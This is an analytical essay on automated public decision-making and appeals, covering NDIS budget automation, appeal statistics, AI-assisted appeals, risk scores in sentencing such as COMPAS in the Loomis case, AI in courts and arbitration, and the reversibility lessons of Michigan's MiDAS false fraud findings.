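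Suppose an assessor records that a man needs help showering three times a week, when he needs it every day. The Tribunal can order a new assessment, and his budget should rise. But suppose the assessment is accurate, and the budget method allows $18,000 for supports that cost him $26,000 because his town has only one provider. The delegate applied the method correctly, so the Tribunal has no error to correct. The memorandum states that the rules may set an amount below the actual cost of a support and may cap funding for particular kinds of support.

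The early reports were therefore too sweeping about the assessment but largely right about the total. Brennan and colleagues feared that the Tribunal could only order another assessment, leaving the agency to set the budget. The department's account suggests that the Tribunal could approve a new budget itself, since a delegate can. No case will test this before new planning begins on 1 April 2027. Either way, the participant is like the tenant under the minister's formula, who could contest the sum in her own case but not the fraction used to calculate it. PWDA, the disability organisation, has asked the government at least to explain publicly how scores become funding.

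The August law also permits the agency to fully automate some decisions, mainly the processing of more than 660,000 payment claims a day. These don't include assessments and budgets, but the minister can add them by an instrument that Parliament may disallow. A person has the same right to merits review whether a computer or an official made the decision. Outside the review process, though, only the agency's chief executive can replace a computer's decision, and she can't delegate that power. Brennan and colleagues predict a bottleneck, because every such request would have to go through the chief executive's office. They also object that nothing obliges her to consider a request.

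Some of the new safeguards provide parts of a working appeal. Where the law already requires a notice, the agency must state in it that a computer made the decision, although the decision remains valid if the agency omits this. The annual report must describe the kinds of automated decision that the chief executive found to be wrong, which could expose a repeated error, but it need not include the number of wrong decisions. Participants also gain rights that Robodebt's victims would have valued. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) explains that the agency must tell a participant why it thinks she owes a debt and give her 28 days to respond.

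Under another late change, if someone asks for a reassessment because their circumstances have changed and the agency hasn't decided within 90 days, the law treats the request as refused. Abiri argues that an agency's silence should not count as a refusal. Here the rule helps the participant a little, because she can appeal a refusal, while an unanswered request could leave her waiting indefinitely. But she must appeal without any reasons to respond to. An independent review in 2029 must examine how the law has affected appeal rights, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026).

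### The people who never appeal

New cases against the NDIA at the Tribunal rose by 77 per cent in 2024–25, and the agency's decision changed in 73 per cent of cases. Brennan and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that the Tribunal is an essential safeguard. It clearly is for those who reach it, but the figures don't show how many people with equally good cases never appealed.

Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 10,000 people and 5 per cent of them appeal. If 70 per cent of those 500 appeals succeed, reviewers correct 350 errors and the other 9,650 stand. An official could truthfully report that most of these appeals succeed, although the system has corrected only 3.5 per cent of the errors. If twice as many people appealed and half of them won, the success rate would fall to 50 per cent, but reviewers would correct 500 errors.

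In practice an agency can't tell in advance which refusals are wrong, so its published success rate for appeals also includes those by people it refused correctly. Suppose it correctly refused 90,000 people, 1 per cent of them appeal, and all of those lose. That adds 900 appeals and lowers the success rate to 25 per cent. The same 9,650 errors remain, but the agency could now cite the failure of three-quarters of appeals as proof that its decisions are sound. The success rate, whether high or low, doesn't show how often an agency is wrong. Measuring that requires rechecking a random sample of decisions, including those that nobody contested.

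Agencies publish the success rate of appeals more readily than the share of people who appeal. American data on Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide publicly funded health cover to older and disabled people, include both. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025) reports that insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7 per cent of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 per cent of those. About 2.8 million refusals went unchallenged. Many of these were presumably correct, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But if a tenth were wrong, appeals missed nearly as many errors as they corrected.

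People don't appeal if they are ill, ashamed or afraid of annoying the office that pays them, or if they assume that the computer must be right. An agency can rely less on appeals to find its mistakes. When the tenant proves that her tenancy date was wrong, staff can search for every other file with a date from the same faulty source and correct those too, whether or not anyone has complained.

### AI on both sides of an appeal

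Chatbots have made appealing much easier. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies offer AI systems that explain a decision, then tell the claimant what evidence would strengthen her case and when she must file. This would partly offset the advantage of people who can afford lawyers. The article also warns that an agency might design these explanations to discourage appeals. A claimant would be safer with a helper that the agency didn't control.

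A complaint can be better written without making a better case. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of people who sue in American federal courts without a lawyer, found that complaints with signs of AI writing had 37 per cent more citations for their length than other recent complaints. It found no such increase among complaints made on standard forms. More citations may help a judge find the relevant law, or may only give the court more to check.

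The added volume can strain public bodies. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) searched for surges in demand in 12 countries and found 84 potential cases in 11 of them. They included a case only if officials or a reputable outside source had attributed the surge to AI, and officials had done so in 58. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, attributed much of a 55 per cent rise in cases in 2025 to AI-written claims. Some submissions there ran to more than 4,000 pages. The researchers don't claim to have proved that AI caused these surges, some of which began before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. They judge the strain so far to be moderate.

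A surge in appeals isn't necessarily a bad sign. Suppose AI help raises the share of people who appeal from 5 to 30 per cent among those wrongly refused, and from 1 to 10 per cent among those correctly refused. Suppose also that reviewers still uphold 70 per cent of the well-founded appeals and none of the others.

| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals by wrongly refused people | 500 | 3,000 |
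| Appeals by correctly refused people | 900 | 9,000 |
| Errors corrected | 350 | 2,100 |
| Share of all appeals that succeed | 25% | 17.5% |

The system corrects six times as many mistakes, even though a smaller share of appeals succeed. Managers may conclude from the lower success rate that chatbots are filling the queue with hopeless cases, which is partly true. At three hours an appeal, the agency needs about 22 full-time reviewers, up from two or three. If it doesn't hire them, the queue grows, and people with good cases wait behind those with bad ones.

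Governments can respond fastest by making it harder to apply or appeal, through fees, submission limits or mandatory in-person appointments. Schmitz and colleagues found such measures in 14 of their cases and expect them to work, but point out that they mostly deter people who are poor or struggle with technology. A $100 fee would stop some of the 9,000 weak appeals and probably many of the 3,000 strong ones, because a person who has just lost her housing supplement is unlikely to have $100 to spare. Standard forms and identity checks would do less harm, though they take longer to introduce.

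In 21 of the cases, public bodies responded by adopting AI tools, mostly for single steps such as sorting submissions. Nevada's unemployment agency has gone further. Todd Feathers reported in Gizmodo in 2024 that it had hired Google to build a system that would read the transcript and evidence from an appeal hearing and draft a ruling for a human referee to review. Officials hoped to cut hours of work to a few minutes in some cases. A lawyer at Nevada Legal Services objected that the state would save that much time only if referees barely checked the drafts. Factual mistakes would be particularly hard to undo, because a court hearing a further appeal generally has to accept the referee's findings of fact.

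### Whether one machine can hear an appeal from another

In Nevada, a referee reviews the draft before it becomes a ruling, but an agency could let one system reconsider another's decisions without a human. The strongest argument for doing so is that 9,650 people's wrongful refusals were never corrected. A second system could recheck all 10,000 wrongful refusals overnight, without waiting for anyone to complain. If it missed only a tenth of the errors, 1,000 would remain.

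The second system would probably miss more errors than that. Two models that learned from the same files, or that rely on the same wrong tenancy date, will tend to make the same mistakes. If the second system repeated 80 per cent of the first one's errors, 8,000 would stand, but 2,000 would be corrected, far more than the 350 that human reviewers corrected when they had to wait for people to appeal. An agency that can afford such a check should run it, preferably with a system that comes from a different developer and isn't given the first result. The agency should send doubtful refusals to a person.

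This is quality control, however, and it can't replace an appeal. Both systems make the 8,000 remaining errors, so running either one again won't correct them. The tenant has her lease and her own account of when she moved in, which neither system has, and an appeal lets her have that information considered. A machine could read the lease too. If it accepted new evidence, had the power to replace the original decision and gave its real reasons, it would have most of what a working appeal needs, and it would be quicker than a tribunal.

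Impartiality would be harder to secure. The agency that chose the first system would usually choose and configure the reviewing system too, and could adjust it if appeals became expensive. A government can also put pressure on a tribunal, but tribunal members have protected terms and can refuse in public. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel has suggested that agencies consider not using computers to review other decisions, which is sensible advice for now at the last stage of an appeal. A claimant who loses to the reviewing system should be able to appeal to a person outside the agency, who hears her evidence afresh and can order the agency to pay.

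## Machine judgment in courts

Courts hear appeals against decisions by benefits offices, tax authorities and tribunals, so if judges also rely on software, a program's mistake might never be reviewed by anyone who thinks independently of it. Courts can also send people to prison, and the public expects more of their procedures than of an office's. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought adjudication was distinctive because it lets the parties present evidence and reasoned argument for a decision in their favour. An office can calculate a housing supplement without hearing from anyone, but on Fuller's view a court that decided cases this way would hardly be adjudicating.

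### Eric Loomis and his risk score

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included risk scores from COMPAS, a program sold by Northpointe. COMPAS used his criminal file and an interview to rate his risk of misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending, each on a scale from one to ten. Loomis rated high on all three. The judge told him so, ruled out probation partly for that reason, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

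Loomis could check the report's 21 questions and answers about his record, including one that listed 12 earlier arrests. He couldn't find out how much each answer counted toward his score, because Northpointe treated this as a trade secret. The two sides disagreed about whether being a man had raised the score. His expert testified that the judge didn't know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

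In Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the justices upheld the sentence. They reasoned that he could correct his answers and argue against the score, and that he and the judge had seen the same report. But they set conditions for future cases:

- A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone, or for how long.
- The score may help a judge assess whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, but may not settle the question.
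- The judge must give other reasons that support the sentence independently.
- The report must warn that the weights are secret, that the score describes groups and not individuals, that some studies raise doubts about race, that nobody has validated COMPAS in Wisconsin, and that its makers did not develop it for sentencing.

The first two conditions are hard to keep apart, because a judge who concludes that a man can't live safely in the community has usually decided to imprison him. The third relies on judges to know whether a score influenced them. Loomis's judge said afterwards that he would have passed the same sentence without the score, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this. He may have been right, but people are bad at identifying what influenced them, like the shoppers who said they had chosen one of several identical pairs of stockings for its quality. And if a score may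 count only when the sentence would stand without it, there is little reason to show it to the judge. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

### Two meanings of an equal score

The warning about race came partly from journalists. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) notes that the justices cited the newsroom's investigation of COMPAS, which covered some 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9 per cent of black people and 23.5 per cent of white people as higher risk. Northpointe disputed the analysis, replying that people with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race.

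Both could be right. Suppose police later rearrest half the defendants in one group of 1,000 and 30 per cent of those in another. In each group, a tool flags 60 per cent of those who are later rearrested, and 60 per cent of the people it flags are rearrested.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Later rearrested | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged and rearrested | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged but not rearrested | 200 | 120 |
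| Share of flagged people rearrested | 60% | 60% |
| Share of people not rearrested whom the tool flagged | 40% (200 of 500) | 17% (120 of 700) |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, as Northpointe wanted. But someone in group A who won't reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged as someone in group B who won't, which was ProPublica's complaint. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on courtroom risk scores, explains that no model can satisfy every such measure of fairness unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the circumstances are highly unusual. To equalise the last row, a court would have to treat the same score differently depending on a defendant's group.

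The figures also depend on the police, because they count rearrests rather than crimes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that many crimes go unreported and that recorded crime varies with police resources. Heavily policed people will therefore look riskier than they are, as closely investigated benefit claimants do. How to share out the errors is a political choice, and in Wisconsin a private company made it in secret.

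### Risk scores after Loomis

Californian voters rejected a law in 2020 that would have replaced cash bail with risk scores, but courts went on using the scores. Most of the tools are still simple points systems. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one real use of advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. They also report that six pretrial tools, given one defendant who will offend or miss court and one who won't, rate the first as the higher risk between 64 and 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

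In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues simulated bail decisions with a machine-learning model. They estimated that using it could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people jailed, or reduce the number jailed by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. Real judges had released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk nearly as often as those with a 48 per cent risk.

Courtroom results have been far less impressive. In the first randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases, judges who saw the Public Safety Assessment score followed its recommendation 70 per cent of the time. They made no fewer mistakes about who would reoffend than judges who didn't see it. In Virginia, the influence of scores on sentencing faded over the years. These findings offer some reassurance that judges won't simply obey the computer, but they don't show that judges overrule it wisely. In a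 study of 62 judges, a minority did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. The others were too ready to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although having such an address predicted little. Virginia's judges departed from the recommendations in ways that meant longer sentences for black defendants.

### Where courts use AI to draft or decide

Reports of courts using AI judges need checking. The Nation (2026) says that Estonia uses them for small claims. That story goes back to a 2019 magazine article about a planned pilot. In 2022, Estonia's Ministry of Justice denied that it was developing an AI judge and said it was looking at automating parts of the payment order procedure.

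Chinese courts use software that recommends similar past cases, and some programs warn a judge whose draft sentence departs from the usual range. In 2024 a court in Shenzhen began using a language model that also drafts judgments. The Supreme People's Court's 2022 guidance forbids AI to decide in a judge's place and keeps the judge responsible. Lim and Akdemir (2026), in *Same Words, Different Worlds*, compare Chinese courts with American, British and Australian ones and argue that shared terms such as "transparency" and "fairness" hide deep differences in what courts do. Warnings about unusual sentences, for instance, make judges more consistent but also easier for their superiors to control.

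American judges have mostly taken up AI informally. techyes' *Ai judges arbitration* describes a review by Daniel Ho and Helena Lyng-Olsen, who found court staff using AI to sort filings, and judges or their staff using it to build case timelines. Some also asked language models for legal analysis or to predict how a case might end, uses the researchers consider riskier. In July 2025, two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew error-filled rulings, and they later told the Senate that members of their staff had used chatbots in preparing them. That summer, the federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance cautioning judges against delegating core judicial functions to AI.

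Arbitrators, whom the parties to a dispute choose instead of a court, have gone further. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone. Both parties have to agree to use it. It analyses the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, edits and signs. The human formally makes the decision, but how far the AI's draft determines the outcome in practice depends on how carefully the arbitrator reads.

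Higher courts have begun to limit how judges use AI. In January 2023 a Colombian judge ruled that an insurer must waive an autistic child's medical fees, and his judgment quoted ChatGPT's answers to his questions about the case. Colombia's Constitutional Court upheld his use of the chatbot in judgment T-323 of 2024, because he had reached his decision before consulting it. But the court held that AI may not replace a judge's reasoning, that judges must disclose and check what they use, and that the judiciary's governing body must issue guidelines. In October 2025 a stricter Argentine appeals court annulled a criminal conviction because the trial judge had left in his ruling a chatbot's remark that the passage was ready to copy and paste, and nobody could tell how much of the reasoning was his.

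The two cases are consistent if the test is whether a judge, rather than a machine, made the decision. That test is hard to apply, since the Argentine judge was caught only because he forgot to delete a sentence.

### A judge who could have been the defendant

Colombia's rule assumes that a person ought to do the judging. If machines came to judge more accurately than people, it would need a defence that didn't rest on results. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, offer one, which runs roughly like this:

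1. Citizens of a democracy are equals, so those who judge others should be open to judgment themselves.
2. When judge and defendant could have changed places, both can see the verdict as a limit that the community has placed on itself, and the judge has reason to feel its gravity.
3. A machine can't change places with a defendant.
4. Its verdict therefore lacks something that democratic judgment needs, however accurate it is.

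Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror decides one case, then goes home to live under the same law. They add, half-jokingly, that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) later argued in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that changing places like this makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. A program could shorten sentences for people who meet some condition, but they would presumably call this only a more lenient rule.

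Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that the ideal serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve by other means. For example, if one of those ends is to discourage cruelty, a legislature could cap the sentences AI judges may pass. This is a good reply to anyone who values the exchange of roles for its effects, but it doesn't answer Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's second step, because they value the exchange for itself.

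Sparks and Jayaram dispute that step. Many judges sit for decades and rule on people much poorer than themselves, whose situation they are unlikely ever to share. If the test requires a realistic prospect of exchanging roles, these judges fail it too, but if a mere possibility is enough, the test is too easy to pass. Sparks and Jayaram imagine a society that picks lifelong rulers at random in childhood and gives them wide discretion. Any subject might have been a ruler, but nobody would call the rulers' decisions democratic. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson treat the ideal as a matter of degree, which partly answers the objection, but then few institutions besides the jury come close to it.

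### Someone to blame

Sparks and Jayaram look for the exchange instead in the defendant's ability to evaluate the judge who evaluates him. He can call her decision mistaken, but he can also resent it and blame her, and because she is a person, his blame can hurt. In a caste system, by contrast, it is considered improper for the lower castes to blame the upper ones. People can criticise a program, but it makes little sense to resent one. They can blame its designers, who are far from the courtroom and may truthfully say they didn't foresee the case. Sparks and Jayaram aren't sure how much this matters, and allow that being able to criticise may be enough.

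Sparks and Jayaram's test does better with long-serving judges. A judge who has sat for 25 years and never been poor still has to face the man she sentences and sign her reasons. But her tenure exists partly to protect her from other people's anger. Their proposal is weakest where it welcomes blame as a way for people to help negotiate how the law applies to them. If a judge is more lenient because one defendant's mother glares at her, the next defendant, who came to court alone, is worse off. It also brings back the dependence on an official's feelings that they wanted automation to remove. Blame is easier to defend as a way to ensure that somebody is responsible for the decision. A named judge who adopts a machine's draft could take that responsibility, provided she is able to reject the draft.

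Neither test does much for people who now get no hearing. Suppose a landlord keeps a tenant's $900 deposit. A lawyer would cost her more than that, and the court can't hear her case for a year, so she gives up. A machine could read the lease, the photographs and the landlord's answer, and rule within a day. She couldn't change places with the machine or make it feel ashamed, but she can't do either now, because no judge hears her case. Insisting on a human judge here protects an ideal but leaves her without a ruling.

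But cheap rulings would also help landlords and debt collectors. The Pew Charitable Trusts reported in 2020 that debt claims had come to dominate American civil courts, and that more than 70 per cent of debt-collection suits ended in an automatic win for the collector, usually because the person sued never responded. If a ruling cost a dollar, collectors could file many more suits. A court could let people with small claims choose a machine ruling, but bar machine rulings against anyone who hasn't responded, and give the losing party a prompt hearing before a judge. Tenants could then get rulings they can't get today without debtors losing any protection they have now.

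### How fair people find a machine judge

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in which Americans read a story about a man who loses a legal decision, then rated the fairness of the procedure from one to seven. In the first experiment, with 1,710 people, the man either fails to get a refund for a $2,500 camera, is refused bail on a drugs charge, or gets the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man got a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision was made. The second experiment repeated the bail story with 5,086 people.

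| Average change in fairness rating | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John gets a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| The decision can be followed | +0.31 | +0.30 |

A hearing raised fairness ratings for algorithms about as much as for humans, even though John was talking to a computer that transcribed his words. In the second experiment, a hearing and a clear decision together roughly cancelled the penalty for using a machine. Participants rated an algorithm that gave John both as no less fair than a human who gave him neither. This comparison favors the machine, because a good court offers both, but it is the right one for the tenant, whose alternative is worse than either option compared.

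More surprisingly, the researchers did not detect a wider gap for a prison sentence than for a camera. They estimated that beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29 per cent of the gap, beliefs about thoroughness for 27 per cent, and the feeling that John had been able to speak for himself for only 2 per cent. These estimates rest on assumptions that the data can't test. If the estimates are roughly right, people will accept machine judges more readily as evidence of accuracy builds up. But participants were not easily convinced, since the gap remained even though the stories described both kinds of judge as highly accurate.

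Newer studies add a human who makes the final decision. NJB's seminar notice, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, describes one in which participants assessed a human court, a robot court, or a judge advised by an algorithm, where the judge reviewed the case either thoroughly or briefly. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, report results from 7,651 people who read about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Adding a judge closed the fairness gap completely, even when the judge barely looked at the case. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, also found that people rated joint human-AI decisions much like human ones.

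Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal reviewer makes a flawed system look legitimate. Waldman and Martin's participants had also been susceptible to this. The judge's presence closed the gap for white and for conservative participants, but only partly for black liberals. A court that judged its procedure by average approval would miss this difference. It ought to consider black liberals' opinion, because black defendants in their country have had particular reason to distrust risk scores.

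### Arbitration and the criminal courts

Consent greatly affects what a machine may fairly decide. Two building firms that choose an AI arbitrator for a dispute over an invoice know what they are agreeing to, and either can refuse and hire a person. They may reasonably give up a hearing, detailed reasons and someone to blame in return for a quick answer. The state's courts still enforce arbitration awards and set them aside only on narrow grounds, but here they are enforcing an agreement that both firms made freely.

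John Smith's case is more troubling, because he "agreed" to arbitration by buying a camera from a shop whose terms required it, much as a claimant agrees to automation by ticking a box. If the shop also picks the arbitration service, and the service wants more of the shop's business, an AI arbitrator could quietly favour shops in every case it hears. A customer needs a real choice when the dispute arises and he knows what is at stake.

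A criminal defendant can't choose to stay out of court. In many American courts he can give up a jury and let a judge decide alone, so a legislature might one day offer him a machine on similar terms. Plea bargaining would put pressure on that choice. Loomis faced five charges and pleaded guilty to two, and a prosecutor who can offer a lighter charge in exchange for a plea could offer one in exchange for a machine trial. Even if the defendant chose freely, he couldn't waive the public's own claim to know that the verdict was justified, which it has because a criminal court condemns people in its name.

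The stakes also differ, because money can correct a wrong $2,500 arbitration award, but no later ruling can give a wrongly convicted man back his years in prison. For now, the case for machine rulings is good where both sides freely choose them, and where the real alternative is no ruling at all. It is much weaker in criminal courts, where a judge who uses a machine's advice should be able to say what she would have decided without it, preferably by writing down her decision before she sees the advice.

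## Undoing decisions and withdrawing the system

Reversibility is the ability to undo a decision and its effects, or to withdraw a system and govern without it. It depends on preparations that someone has to make and pay for while everything still seems to be working. A government might think it safe to automate benefits and tax offices as long as it can undo whatever goes wrong, because these offices, unlike criminal courts, mostly make decisions about money, which the state can repay.

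### What an agency may have to reverse

Suppose a housing agency refuses a tenant a payment because its records give the wrong start date for her tenancy. To reverse the decision, the agency needs her file as it stood when the decision was made, the version of the software that read it, and an official with the power to pay her. If staff have since overwritten the date, nobody may be able to tell why she was refused.

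Staff can't find and correct every other refusal that relied on the same faulty source unless they can search the files by where each fact came from, which is impossible if the agency kept only the final scores. They also need the tenants' current addresses and the money to pay them what they missed. If 4,000 tenants each missed $300 a month for a year, the agency owes them $14.4 million, which it probably hasn't budgeted for.

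The agency may also want to take back the power it delegated and stop using the software. It then needs people who can decide claims without it, a lawful procedure for them to follow, and a contract that lets the agency leave with its data in a form another system can read. Somebody must also be able to order the change. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on public control of AI, uses the term "authoritative corrigibility" for an institution's capacity to turn a well-founded challenge into a decision that changes practice. The review points out that an advisory panel doesn't provide this if its findings never reach the people who control the contract.

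### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency built MiDAS to replace a 30-year-old mainframe, pay only people entitled to benefits, and save money by cutting more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff. The project took 26 months and cost $44.4 million, according to Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* adds that the agency laid off hundreds of employees who used to investigate fraud.

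The system went live in October 2013. When it flagged a claim as possible fraud, it posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account. According to the claimants' later lawsuit, the questionnaire didn't explain why the claim was flagged. The software could then record a finding of fraud without any official looking at the case. The claimant had to repay the benefits and pay a 400 per cent penalty, the highest in the country, so someone who had received $10,000 would owe $50,000 plus interest. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds. In little more than a year, the agency's penalty fund grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million.

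The agency stopped making purely automatic findings in September 2015, under pressure from the federal government and a lawsuit. In *Automated Stategraft*, Kohl quotes the company that built the system as saying officials considered turning it off only when it became "a big enough issue in the papers".

In August 2017 Michigan announced the results of a review of more than 62,000 cases in which people had faced a fraud penalty and not appealed. It reversed about 44,000 of them and refunded $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). Charette reports that the software had decided 40,195 cases alone, of which 85 per cent were wrong, and that officials had some part in another 22,589, of which 44 per cent were wrong. If the two groups of cases were otherwise similar, human involvement roughly halved the error rate, but nearly half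 of the findings involving officials were still wrong. The better-known error rate of 93 per cent, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), came from an earlier, partial check.

Grant Bauserman had collected benefits for about six months after leaving his job. In December 2014 the agency told him that he had misled it and owed $19,910. He protested online, on time. The agency forwarded his protest to the state's hearing office, which sent it back. In June 2015, while the protest was still pending, the state took his tax refund. That September the agency read what he had submitted and declared its findings "null and void". It later returned his money.

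Bauserman had sued by then, and the courts spent the next seven years deciding whether he could. An appeals court dismissed the claims as too late in 2017 because it counted the six-month time limit from the notices of fraud. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court counted from the date the state first took each plaintiff's property, which saved the claims of Bauserman and Teddy Broe, but a third plaintiff had still filed too late. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the court's seven justices held that people can claim damages when the state violates their constitutional rights and no other adequate remedy exists. Two of the three dissenters thought that only the legislature could create such a claim. The third would have kept an older test, under which courts could sometimes award damages, but thought Bauserman's case failed it. Three months after the ruling, the state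 agreed to pay $20 million. A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after Bauserman sued.

### Cancelling a debt and undoing its effects

The agency cancelled Bauserman's debt fairly quickly, within ten months, but cancelling a false debt doesn't repair the damage it has already done. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes people who lost homes to foreclosure, had cars repossessed or went bankrupt, and were still failing credit checks years after the state had refunded them. Many spent the refund on the lawyers they had needed to get it.

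The refunds averaged only about $470 for each reversed case, presumably because the state had not yet collected most of what it had demanded. The settlement paid more but reached far fewer people. About 3,200 shared it, receiving an average of $6,250 each before legal fees, according to the news site Bridge Michigan, with extra for those whose lives the accusation had badly disrupted. They were roughly one in 12 of the people falsely accused. They had to register and file a claim by deadlines in April 2023, and Michigan Public (2022) reported that people whose money the state had first taken before a certain date could not claim. Attorney General Dana Nessel, who had agreed to the settlement for the state, acknowledged that it "cannot undo the hardships these residents faced" (Michigan Attorney General's *Bauserman Unemployment Insurance Agency False Fraud Class Action Deadline Nears* (2023)).

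Some people didn't even get their debts cancelled. Kohl, a law professor who has represented claimants, wrote in 2024 that the agency still treated a finding as final if the person hadn't appealed within 30 days, even if they had never received it. She also wrote that some people were still losing wages. The 2017 review was meant to help people who hadn't appealed, so either it didn't cover these cases or the reviewers upheld the findings.

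An agency can undo more of the harm if it records everyone it told about a debt. When it cancels the debt, it can then write to the tax office, the credit agencies and the employer who was deducting the wages, but it can't return a house that now belongs to somebody else. Australia's Robodebt refunds and the Dutch payments to parents had the same limit.

### Eleven years to replace the software

Michigan stopped MiDAS's automatic fraud findings with a single decision, but it took 11 more years to replace the system. In 2020, when the pandemic closed businesses, the system flagged 540,000 of 1.7 million claims as possible fraud, which froze payments for weeks or months. Bridge Michigan reported that officials had known for years that the system was faulty. Some of the flags were correct, since the state paid billions of dollars to fraudsters during the pandemic.

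In April 2023 the state hired the consultancy Deloitte to replace MiDAS and the website that claimants used (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *New, modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing* (2023)). The agency's director expected the $78 million system to be fully working by 2025, but the tax functions for employers were due to open in December 2025 and the benefit functions in summer 2026 (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Employers can get an early look at UIA's upcoming computer system* (2025)).

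The benefits side finally opened on 9 November 2026 (Briscoe 2026, *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*). To move the records, the agency had closed its website, phone lines and local offices for a week. Claimants who hadn't confirmed their job searches before the shutdown faced late payments, and claimants can no longer file or confirm a claim entirely by ordinary phone call (Briscoe 2026, *Michigan unemployment service to be down for a week beginning Monday afternoon*). They therefore have one fewer option if the website fails.

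### Why agencies can't simply switch off

An agency can keep the legal right to stop an AI system and still be unable to use that right, because it has no other way to do the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about finance, medicine and other services that come to rely on AI.

When Michigan laid off its investigators, it lost the people who knew how to tell a mistake from a fraud. Staff who stay may lose the skill too. *AI Debris* (2026) uses the term "capability debris" for judgement that doesn't come back when an organisation removes the software that displaced it. That argument is conceptual, and few researchers have measured the loss in public offices. The closest evidence comes from other occupations. For example, after the Polish doctors had got used to AI, they found fewer growths without it than they had before. Recruits may never acquire the skill at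 all. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar code library. Those who could use an AI assistant while learning averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those who worked without one.

Suppliers are another obstacle. Michigan left MiDAS by hiring a company that, according to Kohl, already supported the unemployment systems of 15 states, so the state changed suppliers but did not become less dependent on one. Britain's competition regulator found in 2025 that fewer than 1 per cent of cloud-computing customers switch provider in a year. Contracts can make leaving easier. Under the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, customers of cloud services can generally leave with two months' notice and take their data, though they still need people who understand it. From January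 2027, providers will not be allowed to charge them for switching.

Laws can also come to depend on the software. If Australia's health department switched off the aged care algorithm, whose results assessors must accept, it would probably need new rules before it could lawfully assign anyone a level of ongoing support. Some workloads have grown too large for people to take over. Australia's disability scheme receives 660,000 payment claims each day, and processing them would take about 1,500 officials even at one minute per claim.

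*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which rebuilding human capacity would cost so much that no institution would rationally attempt it. The paper speculates about 2049, but an ordinary agency could reach a smaller version of this threshold much sooner. Once the agency has let its staff go, returning to human decisions becomes more expensive each year compared with patching the software.

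### Safeguards and their costs

The cheapest protection is to suspend a decision while the person appeals. American households that ask for a hearing in time can usually keep receiving food aid at the old rate until the hearing, though they must repay it if they lose. Suppose 100 people appeal against losing $300 a month, each appeal takes four months, and 40 of them win. Paying everyone in the meantime costs $120,000. The 60 who lose receive $72,000 of that, and the agency won't recover all of the $72,000. If the agency doesn't pay during the appeals, the 40 who win each wrongly go without $1,200 in the meantime, and some may lose their homes.

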